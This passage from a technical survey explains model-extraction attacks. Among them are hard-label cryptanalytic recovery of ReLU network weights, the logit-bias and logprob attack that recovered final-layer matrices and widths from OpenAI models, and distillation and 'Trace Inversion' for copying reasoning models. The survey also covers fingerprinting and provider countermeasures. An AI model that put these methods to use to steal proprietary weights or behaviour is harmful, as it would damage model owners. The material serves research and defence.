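The attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and answers "below" if $y$ is less than the $f(x)$ from the earlier example and "above" otherwise. For $x = 3$ it answers "below" at $y = 0$ and "above" at $y = 10$. The attacker tries $y = 5$, then 7.5, and keeps halving the interval. After 30 queries, the attacker knows the boundary is at 6, to within about a hundred-millionth. The boundary is the graph of $f$, so it bends at $x = 1$ and $x = 4$. In this case the labels reveal everything the raw output would, but the attacker needs about 30 queries for each value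 of $f$.

A decision boundary generally consists of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a neuron's kink. The first attack to exploit this, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), worked on networks with up to 100,000 weights in several hours on one processor core. But each additional neuron doubled the number of queries, so the attack could handle a network with many weights only if it had very few neurons.

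At Eurocrypt 2025, a team that included Carlini and Adi Shamir presented an attack whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The attacker collects points where the decision boundary bends, groups those that belong to the same neuron, and calculates the neuron's weights from each group. To find their overall sign, the attacker follows the boundary in both directions from a bend. The next bend caused by a later layer usually comes sooner on the side where the neuron is active.

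In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) didn't test this attack on trained networks with labels alone. They report that their program had access to gradients (the exact slopes inside the network) or to the identity of the neurons while it found the points, grouped them and calculated the weights. The program that determined the signs also read the network's internal states. They left the time for grouping out of their measurements and acknowledged that a simple implementation would need weeks. They later added a demonstration that used only labels, but on a network whose weights were artificial rather than trained.

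### Neurons that never switch

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that the attack is polynomial. The attacker must observe every neuron switching, but some neurons hardly ever do. For example, a neuron in the third layer might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + 3b + 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of ReLU neurons in the second. Neither can be negative, so the value is always at least 1. The neuron therefore never switches, and the attacker has no kink to find.

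The attack can safely ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always active affects every later layer, and Ito and colleagues show that ignoring it causes errors that stop the attack. In trained networks, they found neurons that were almost always active, and the number of queries needed to see some of them switch off grew exponentially with depth.

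Canales-Martínez and colleagues had seen always-active neurons only in untrained networks, and expected the next layer's weights to absorb them anyway. The two findings may not conflict, because the papers studied different networks. But an attack must recover every neuron that matters, so a few exceptions can refute a claim about all ReLU networks.

Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy. An always-active neuron passes on $2a + 3b + 1$, so its weights affect where the neurons in the next layer switch, and the attacker can infer the information they need from those switching points. The copy may differ from the original on an input that makes the always-active neuron switch, but such inputs are too rare to matter much. Their objection therefore counts against the claim that an attacker can make an exact copy with polynomial resources, and much less against the claim that they can make a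 copy that works almost everywhere.

### The attacks of 2026

The same three researchers then carried out what they believe is the first complete extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). Another team had done this with raw outputs earlier in 2026. To find a neuron's sign, the attacker translates its recovered weights into a direction in the input space and measures the angle between that direction and the perpendicular to each of the two boundary pieces that meet at a bend. Over many bends, the cosine of this angle varies more on the side where the neuron is active, which reveals the sign. The attacker has already measured the boundary pieces, so this step needs no further queries. In a separate test on a network with five layers of 128 neurons, the method found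 506 of 510 signs.

The networks in the complete extraction were much smaller, with four or six layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs. The networks were trained on pictures of digits and clothes, so this figure doesn't show how well the copies would do in normal use.

Chen and colleagues found a faster way to group the bends. Their method took about a minute to group 2,000 of them, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the method from Eurocrypt 2025. They also attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for recognising digits. Convolutional networks apply the same few weights to every part of an image, so the attacker can combine evidence from different parts.

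Other researchers have studied networks that use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, so it still has a kink. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered the weight ratios of 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest layer of one leaky network, and of none in the ReLU version. Leaky networks were not easier to recover in every layer and architecture. When Biswas and colleagues stopped their program from reading the original weights during the search for signs, it got more of the signs wrong, yet the finished copy still agreed with the original on most inputs. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that an attacker has found the right weights.

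The table shows what each of these attacks could see apart from the labels. In all of them the attacker knew the architecture.

| Attack | Network | What it recovered | Other access to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 4 or 6 layers of 16 neurons | All neurons except those that are always or almost always off | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 layers of 64 neurons | Weights without signs for two layers and 26 neurons of the third | None |
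| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5 | The convolutional layers | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 layers of 256 neurons and one of 64 | Weights without signs for the first layer and 238 of 256 neurons in the second | Gradients, to find the bends |
| Biswas and colleagues | Two photograph classifiers | Copies that agreed with the originals on 56% and 58% of inputs | Gradients, internal values and weights |

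The attack needs far more queries when the interface returns only labels. Chen and colleagues needed about 2.1 billion queries to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, which have around 2,550 weights. That is roughly 800,000 queries per weight, compared with 30 in the largest experiment of 2020, which used raw outputs on a different kind of network.

Keeping the architecture secret gives networks of this kind little extra protection. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) start by guessing that a layer has one neuron and increase the guess step by step. If the guess is three too high, the weights they calculate for the next layer end in three zeros, because nothing connects to neurons that don't exist. Their complete attacks need raw outputs but no access to the inside of the network.

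*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for convolutional networks. Each neuron in these networks takes input from a small patch of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero, and the positions of the nonzero weights show the size and spacing of the patches. The method found the right architecture for every network tested, both from raw outputs and from labels. It works on weights that another attack has already recovered, so it needs whatever access that attack requires.

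### Why a language model is different

The attacks on small networks rely on changing an input by a tiny amount and observing how the output changes. Users of a language model can't do this because they submit tokens, and the model converts each token to a fixed list of numbers. They can submit "Paris" or "Lyon", but not a point a millionth of the way between the two lists. Canales-Martínez and colleagues name text as an open problem for this reason. They also name transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

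A transformer's graph is also curved rather than made of flat pieces. Attention, the transformer's central operation, multiplies together numbers that each depend on the prompt. The simplest case is $x \cdot x$, whose graph is curved everywhere. Normalisation, which divides a list of numbers by a measure of their overall size, adds more curvature. Many language models also replace ReLU with a smooth function, which has no kinks. In a curved graph the slope changes everywhere, so a change in slope no longer shows that a neuron has switched.

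Curvature doesn't rule out recovery in principle. In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved that the outputs of a network with the smooth sigmoid function determine its architecture and weights, apart from changes that don't affect the outputs, such as reordering neurons. But his proof assumes that the attacker knows the outputs perfectly, and a customer's knowledge of them is far from perfect.

The server returns randomly chosen tokens, so a customer has to estimate each token's probability by sampling. If "Paris" has a 67% chance of being the next token, the customer needs about 220,000 samples to measure that chance with a typical error of a tenth of a percentage point. Each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many samples. If the server always returns the most likely token, the customer learns only which token that is, known as a hard label, and not its probability.

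Rounding makes the outputs even less precise. Companies usually run language models in 16-bit arithmetic or less, which keeps about three significant digits, while the 2020 attack needed 64-bit arithmetic and still had to correct its errors. Partly for this reason, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which tries to extract weights by measuring a chip's power consumption, says the query attacks don't apply to its own 16-bit convolutional networks. Rounding alone may not protect a model, though. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) cites a paper titled "Output rounding is not a free defense against cryptanalytic neural network extraction".

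A model with a trillion weights is also 800,000 times as large as the photograph classifier whose signs Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered, and it has many more layers in which errors can build up. The last layer is easier to attack than the rest because it is a single matrix multiplication, and researchers have recovered it from commercial models. Nobody has shown a method that recovers the earlier layers from text, or proved that such a method is impossible.

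### The least it could cost

Even without a method, one can calculate how many answers an attacker would need at the very least. Suppose a model has $10^{12}$ weights of 8 bits each, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits in total. As Biswas and colleagues note, an answer chosen from $K$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that is about 17.6 bits per token, so the attacker needs at least

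$$\frac{8\times 10^{12}}{17.6} \approx 4.5\times 10^{11}\ \text{tokens}$$

At an assumed $20 per million tokens, this would cost about $9 million. Receiving the tokens over a thousand connections, at 100 tokens a second each, would take 53 days.

With fewer tokens, there are more possible sets of weights than possible series of answers, so some different sets must produce the same answers. Excluding differences that don't affect the network's output, such as the order of neurons in a layer, barely changes the total. The order of 10,000 neurons accounts for about 118,000 bits, but if each neuron has 10,000 weights at 8 bits each, the layer has 800 million bits.

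The real minimum could be higher or lower. A token carries 17.6 bits only if all tokens are equally likely, and real text is much more predictable. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" reveals almost nothing about its weights. At one bit per token, the minimum cost would be $160 million. But 4-bit weights would halve the minimum, and so would any pattern in the weights that allowed them to be compressed to half their size. An interface that returned probabilities would also reveal more with each token.

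But $9 million would buy only the answers, and the attacker would still have to work out the weights from them. AES encryption shows how hard that can be. Two encrypted blocks whose original contents are known almost certainly determine the 128-bit key, but no one knows a feasible way to calculate it from them.

Existing attacks on networks also need far more answers than the minimum. At the LeNet-5 rate of 800,000 queries per weight, with one token per query, recovering a trillion weights would cost about $16 trillion. This figure is only illustrative, because the attack doesn't work on language models and a better one might need far fewer queries.

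A wealthy rival could easily spend $9 million on tokens, so a provider can't rely on their price to protect the weights. But nobody knows how to work out the weights from the answers. A rival who only wants the model's behaviour can use the same answers to train a copy.

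## What have researchers recovered from commercial language models?

The attacks on small networks start at the input, where a language model accepts only whole tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues started at the output, with the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that turns the model's last hidden state into logits. They recovered this matrix from two OpenAI models for less than $20.

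### Counting dimensions

$\mathbf{W}$ has one row for every token in the vocabulary but only $h$ columns, where $h$ is the model's width. Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2:

$$\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
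| C | (2, 2) | (2, 2, 4, 2) |

The third list of logits is 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. Its last entry, for example, is 0.8 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2. Every further prompt would give a mixture of the first two lists, because any pair of hidden numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by $\mathbf{W}$ preserves the proportions. An attacker who sees only the logits can therefore find the width by collecting lists until each new one is a mixture of those already collected. In this example two lists are enough, so the width is 2.

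For a real model, the attacker puts the lists from $n$ prompts side by side in a table $\mathbf{Q}$. Then

$$\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{H}$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{H}$ are the secret hidden states. The lists span at most $h$ dimensions, and in practice almost always exactly $h$ once the attacker has used more than $h$ different prompts.

Servers round their numbers, so a real third list would differ slightly from the exact mixture and appear to be new. Carlini and colleagues therefore use the singular value decomposition, which splits a table into independent patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. For the three lists above, the singular values are about 9.16, 3.02 and 0. Rounding would turn the 0 into a small positive number, so the attacker looks for the largest relative drop from one value to the next.

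On five of six open models, this method gave the true width to within one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but appeared to have 757. The researchers looked inside the model and found that, at its usual precision, its hidden states did vary in only 757 directions.

The same lists also reveal $\mathbf{W}$, though in different coordinates. Here are the first two lists from the toy model, written as columns:

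$$\tilde{\mathbf{W}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \mathbf{W} \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An attacker can use this matrix in place of the original. With the hidden state (0.8, 0.4), it gives (2, 2, 4, 2), the logits for prompt C. The original matrix gives the same logits with the owner's hidden state for that prompt, (2, 2). In general, the attacker gets $\tilde{\mathbf{W}} = \mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{G}$, where $\mathbf{G}$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. Carlini and colleagues calculate $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$ from the singular value decomposition because that method uses all the prompts, which reduces the effect of rounding.

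They also prove that no number of queries can determine $\mathbf{W}$ exactly, because the owner could rotate all the hidden states in a transformer and adjust the other weights to match without changing any output.

### Rebuilding the logits

OpenAI's interface returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers rebuilt the complete lists using logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens.

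Suppose "Paris", "Lyon" and "the" have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the interface shows only the top two logprobs. The attacker adds 10 to the logit of "the". The interface now returns about −0.0005 for "the" and −8.0005 for "Paris". The difference is 8, and subtracting the added 10 leaves −2, so the original logit of "the" was 2 below that of "Paris". In general, if $R$ is the likeliest token and the attacker adds $B$ to the logit of token $i$, the logprobs $y$ give the difference between the logits $z$:

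$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

With five logprobs per query, the attacker can compare four tokens with the reference token $R$ at a time. Recovering the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt, but finding the model's width $h$ requires the logits of only slightly more than $h$ tokens.

Carlini and colleagues saved money by making the model repeat one token. They added a large bias to that token so that the model kept producing it, and a smaller bias to four others so that the API also returned their logprobs. Each repetition lengthened the text, creating a new prompt, so one query provided data on many prompts.

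The attack also works on much more restricted interfaces. Suppose the interface shows only the top token's logprob and lets users do nothing but lower a logit by 1. If lowering "Lyon" raises the probability of "Paris" from 66.5% to 78.7%, then "Lyon" had a probability of

$$\frac{1 - 0.665/0.787}{1 - 1/e} \approx 24.5\%$$

An attacker can recover the logits even from an interface that doesn't return logprobs, if it lets users add a bias to a token's logit. Suppose the model answers "Paris", whose logit is 1 higher than that of "Lyon". The attacker raises the bias on "Lyon" until the model answers "Lyon" instead, which happens just above 1, and so learns the difference between the two logits. The best version of this attack needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the attack that used five logprobs.

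### The results on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
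| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers extracted the whole matrix from ada and babbage, using under 20 million and under 40 million queries respectively. The errors were 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix. They did not extract the whole matrix from the other three models, to keep the weights secure.

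Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and used it on another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. OpenAI's interface gave slightly different answers to identical queries, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware. The researchers worked out which copy had answered each query by measuring the gap between the logprobs of the two most likely tokens, which doesn't change when a bias is applied to other tokens.

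"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" estimates the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo (the length of its internal vectors) from nearly 6,000 lists of next-token probabilities. The singular values of these lists drop sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which suggests a width in that range. The paper's guess is nevertheless 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted lists would explain the overestimate. Carlini and colleagues know the widths of the versions they tested but did not publish them, so the published evidence can't show whether this guess was right.

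### What the last layer gives away

$\mathbf{W}$ accounts for only about 1.9% of the weights in the smallest LLaMA model and 0.4% in the version with 65 billion weights. The share falls because doubling a model's width doubles the size of $\mathbf{W}$ but roughly quadruples the size of every layer before it.

An attacker who has only this matrix can't run the model, because the matrix's input is the hidden states that all the other layers calculate. Carlini and colleagues explain that the attack doesn't extend to the next layer because it depends on a property of linear calculations that a single nonlinear step breaks.

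The model's total size depends on both its width and its number of layers. A standard transformer with $L$ layers and width $h$ has roughly $12 L h^2$ weights, not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back. At a width of 4,096, a model has about 6.4 billion of these weights with 32 layers and about 12.9 billion with 64. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion weights per token, because most known models of that width do. They warned that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

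The attack also reveals how a model rescales its hidden state just before the last layer. Most language models use one of two methods. One of them, LayerNorm, first shifts the numbers in the hidden state so that their average is zero, which removes one dimension. If an attacker subtracts the average list of logits from all the lists and the dimension count falls by one, the model uses LayerNorm. The count fell by one for both ada and babbage.

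Knowing the slice of possible logit lists makes other attacks easier. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knows the slice for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo can get a complete new list with about 800 queries instead of at least 20,000. A rival could use the complete lists to train a copy of the model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* compresses logprobs in a similar way and uses them to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as a company's private instructions to a chatbot.

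Neither group thought the matrix alone was worth much to a competitor. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences but treated the leak as a security flaw, because it was the first precise theft of any weights from a deployed transformer. Finlayson and colleagues recommended that providers leave their interfaces unchanged, since customers could use the same information to check what they were buying.

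### How providers closed the leak

Carlini and colleagues thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial interfaces. They tested it in November and warned the affected providers in December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

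A customer soon reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, OpenAI had also raised the maximum number of logprobs it showed from five to 20. These are always for the most likely tokens, so an attacker can't choose which logits to see.

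The attack is still possible in principle after the change, using only the bias, but it is more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimate that it costs about ten times as much, which would raise the figure for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from $2,000 to around $20,000.

The researchers had also suggested defences that would mislead the attacker. For example, a provider can add extra columns to $\mathbf{W}$ and feed them random numbers too small to affect the answers. They used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

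Since then, providers have mostly withdrawn logprobs from their newest models, including several in the GPT-5 series. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, which covers models up to GPT-6 Astra, support for individual settings varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. In July 2026, an OpenAI help article still explained how to use logit bias.

Google's Gemini interface has no logit_bias setting, at least according to the 2025 forum thread *We need a logit_bias parameter*. A user there was promised that the idea would go to the product team. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, another user learned that Gemini models did not yet return logprobs to programs written for OpenAI's interface. Google's own interface did return them for Gemini 2.0.

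Weights & Biases, which runs models for its customers, listed both logprobs and logit bias in its documentation in 2026. Offering both reveals nothing new about a model whose weights are already public, but a developer who offered them with a closed model could again expose information about its weights.

When providers stop returning logprobs, customers lose a cheap way to detect unannounced model changes. In the method described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the customer regularly requests a single token and tests whether the average logprobs have shifted.

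### Identifying a model by its outputs

The set of logit lists a model can produce differs from model to model. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) used this difference to tell apart versions of one small model saved at different points in its training. An auditor who has a complete list of logprobs can check which model's set it belongs to without knowing the prompt. This could expose a company that sells someone else's open model in breach of its licence, though a little extra training would hide the match.

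The slice also helps customers work out what a provider has changed. If a model's logits change but its slice stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers. If the slice changes too, $\mathbf{W}$ has changed.

Anyone who has measured a slice can invent lists that lie within it, so finding a list there doesn't prove where it came from. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a property that is much harder to fake. Just before the last layer, nearly every current language model rescales its hidden state to a fixed length. The hidden states therefore lie on the surface of a sphere, and $\mathbf{W}$ stretches that sphere into an ellipse with as many dimensions as the model's width.

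Suppose the toy model rescales its hidden states to length 1. A rival model has the same matrix with the first column doubled. For the hidden state (0.6, 0.8), the rival's logits are (1.2, 0.8, 2, 1.6). This list lies in the toy model's slice, because the toy model's matrix maps the hidden state (1.2, 0.8) to it. But the squared length of that hidden state is 1.44 + 0.64 = 2.08, not 1, so the toy model can't have produced the list.

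Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models. They moved each model's outputs into the other models' slices, as a forger would, and measured their distance from each model's ellipse. The ellipse of the model that had produced an output was always the closest, by several orders of magnitude.

All known methods of forging outputs require an attacker to first work out the ellipse, which takes about $h^2/2$ complete lists, where $h$ is the model's width. A model with a width of 4,096 requires 8.4 million lists. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting the data would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion weights, priced like GPT-4 Turbo, it would have cost $16 million.

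Fitting the ellipse is even harder, because the time required grows with the sixth power of the model's width, so a model twice as wide takes 64 times as long. The researchers succeeded on a model with a width of 64. They estimate that a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They extrapolated this from ellipses with at most 256 dimensions, and they advise readers not to take the estimate too seriously.

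These figures also apply to stealing weights, because finding the ellipse would reveal $\mathbf{W}$ up to a rotation, which is the closest an attacker can get through queries. This last step in recovering even this one layer is therefore impractical for a large model.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers could give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a customer sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's logprobs against the ellipse. The customer would need to have those logprobs, which most interfaces no longer provide. A dishonest customer could also combine genuine logprobs from different answers into a text that the model never wrote. Software that reconstructs prompts from logprobs might detect this, because each list of logprobs contains information about the text that came before it.

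### Number formats and sampling rules

As few as 20 logprobs can reveal how precisely a server stores its logits. The 16-bit format BF16, for example, can store 2.125 and 2.140625 but no number between them. Converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same constant from each logit. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for a constant that, when added back, turns all 20 logprobs into numbers that the format can store. They conclude that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. These findings apply only to the logits, since a server can store the weights in a different format.

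Researchers can infer some design choices from a model's text alone. Many servers exclude unlikely tokens before choosing the next one, for instance by sampling from only the 40 most likely. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed how to infer such rules from outputs. If a customer asks the same open-ended question thousands of times and sees only 40 different first words, the limit is probably 40.

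### Guessing a model's size from its speed and price

Outsiders often try to estimate a model's size from how fast it writes. For each step of the calculation, the chips have to read all the weights in use from memory, so a larger model needs more time or more chips. Suppose a model produces 100 tokens per second, and each chip can read 3 trillion bytes per second. The largest possible number of weights in use depends on how the provider runs the model:

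| Chips | Bits per weight | Tokens per step | Most weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 30 billion |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 240 billion |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 480 billion |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.4 trillion |

The last row assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them in one step. A customer usually doesn't know which row applies, and the estimates differ by a factor of almost 50. The estimates are only upper limits, because a small model can also be slow on a busy server. For a mixture of experts, the total number of weights may be many times larger than the number in use.

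Prices are even harder to interpret. A server can answer many customers at once, reading the weights once for all of them. If a server costs $20 an hour and ten customers each receive 100 tokens per second, a million tokens cost the provider $5.56. With 200 customers at the same speed, a million tokens from the same model cost $0.28. The provider then adds a profit margin or sells at a loss to attract customers.

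Comparing the prices of one provider's models avoids some of these problems, since the models probably run on similar hardware. Even then, a lower price may mean a smaller model, better software or more customers. Benchmark scores are another clue to a model's size. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attempt by Gao to match them with the scores of models of known size. But developers keep improving how they train small models, so a score that once required a very large model may not require one now.

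None of these methods is nearly as accurate as the width measurements that OpenAI confirmed. When gpt-3.5-turbo became cheaper, Finlayson and colleagues suspected that OpenAI might have changed its size, and pointed out that customers could check by measuring its width again. Less than two weeks after the group's last measurement, OpenAI changed its logprobs in a way that made any later check far more expensive.

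## How good a copy can be trained from a model's answers?

A rival who only wants a model's behaviour doesn't need its weights. They can use distillation, which means training another model (the student) on the answers of the original (the teacher). CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Someone who wants a good maths model would send the teacher thousands of maths problems, save the replies, and adjust the student's weights to make those replies more probable. The student is usually a published model that already writes fluently.

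### What the student learns from each token

Suppose the teacher gives "Paris" a 67% chance of being the next token, "Lyon" 24% and "the" 9%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. If the interface returns the teacher's full probabilities $q$, the student can learn from all three numbers by minimising

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to position $t$, $v$ runs through the vocabulary, and $p$ is the student's probability. This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the interface returns only text, the student has to make do with the token $y_t$ that the teacher happened to write:

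$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In both cases, a training step pushes each token's logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability for that token. With text alone, the target is 100% for the token the teacher wrote and 0% for every other token.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from full probabilities | Push from one answer of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
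| Paris | 67% | 50% | +0.17 | +0.50 |
| Lyon | 24% | 30% | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| the | 9% | 20% | −0.11 | −0.20 |

The single answer pushes "Lyon" down harder than "the", although the teacher gives "Lyon" the higher probability. Over many answers to the same prompt, the average push is the same as with full probabilities. But a training set usually contains each prompt only once or a few times, so the student has to learn the alternatives from similar texts. Text has the practical advantage that it can train any student, while full probabilities are hard to use if the two models split text into different tokens.

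### Right answers are easier to copy than mistakes

Early attackers did very well when they could see probabilities. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked services from Amazon and BigML that returned precise confidence scores. One kind of model they copied was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability $p$. The attacker can reverse the last step:

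$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

If a model with one input returns 50% for $x = 0$ and 88% for $x = 1$, then $b$ is 0 and $w$ is about 2. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknown numbers, so 21 queries are normally enough. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that an attacker could still train a copy from the labels alone if the scores were withheld, though this took more queries.

A large network can't be solved with a few equations like these, so the attacker has to train a copy. Jagielski and colleagues explain why the copy won't have the original's weights, or all of its mistakes. Training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights and disagree on some hard cases. A student model can learn the right answer to a maths problem from many sources, including its own earlier training, but it can learn the teacher's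 odd mistakes only from the teacher's answers. Distillation is therefore better at reproducing accuracy than fidelity. The experiments on reasoning below mostly measure accuracy, so they show how capable the students became but leave open how closely they resembled their teachers.

### Does imitation copy ability or only style?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) disputed several groups' reports that their open models, trained on ChatGPT's answers, had nearly caught up with it. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models barely improved unless the training data contained many similar tasks. They had learned to write confident,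 well-organised answers that were often wrong. Starting from a better base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

Two results from early 2025 seem to contradict this. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and used about 800,000 of R1's outputs to train six smaller models. The student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers forced it to keep reasoning for longer.

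The thousand worked solutions came to a few million tokens, too few to contain much of mathematics, while Qwen's developers had trained it on about 18 trillion. Qwen must have learned most of the mathematics before it was trained on the solutions, which taught it to use that knowledge by working at length and checking its steps. The student models of 2023 were smaller and lacked facts, which a sample of chat answers could not supply. Both findings fit the view that imitation is good at bringing out abilities that a model has almost acquired in pretraining, and poor at filling large gaps in its knowledge.

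More recent experiments support this view. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trained a Qwen model on records of another model repairing software. The student solved 21.7% of the test tasks when it could reason before acting but only 5.1% with reasoning switched off. The untrained model lost little without reasoning, so the student had evidently learned a way of working through tasks. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla report in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (2026) that a model trained on its own corrected answers did as well at financial reasoning as one trained on those of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher there supplied nothing that the student couldn't produce itself. All three researchers work for CTGT, which sells such models.

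Training on a teacher's answers can still help a model much more than training without a teacher. DeepSeek also tried to improve the 32-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning alone, where the model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. That model scored 47% on the AIME, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on R1's reasoning.

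How close a student seems to its teacher also depends on the test. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's smallest student, which has 1.5 billion weights, scored 81.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while R1 scored 91.6%. The gap was much wider on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, where the student scored 32.6% and R1 scored 87.1%. On a programming test, the student scored 27.6% and R1 scored 74.9%.

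### Inventing the missing reasoning

The student models of 2025 were trained on full reasoning traces, which OpenAI and Anthropic now hide. Zhang and colleagues tried to replace the hidden traces with invented reasoning, using a method they call Trace Inversion.

The attacker first needs a surrogate, a model that shows its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used either R1 or its smallest student. They took the surrogate's traces and answers for 10,000 questions and had another model condense each trace into a summary like those OpenAI shows. Then they trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to write out the full trace from the question, answer and summary. The training loss is the text loss from above, with the trace as the target.

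Next the attacker sends the target model 10,000 new questions. One of the paper's examples is to find the $k$ for which the vector $k(1,2) + (-3,2)$ is parallel to $(10,-4)$. GPT-5.4 mini returned a few lines of algebra ending with $k = -1/3$, and a vague summary of its plan. From these, the inversion model wrote a long text that begins "Okay, let's see" and derives the answer, followed by a check for other possible cases. Finally, the attacker trains a student model on the invented reasoning followed by the real answer.

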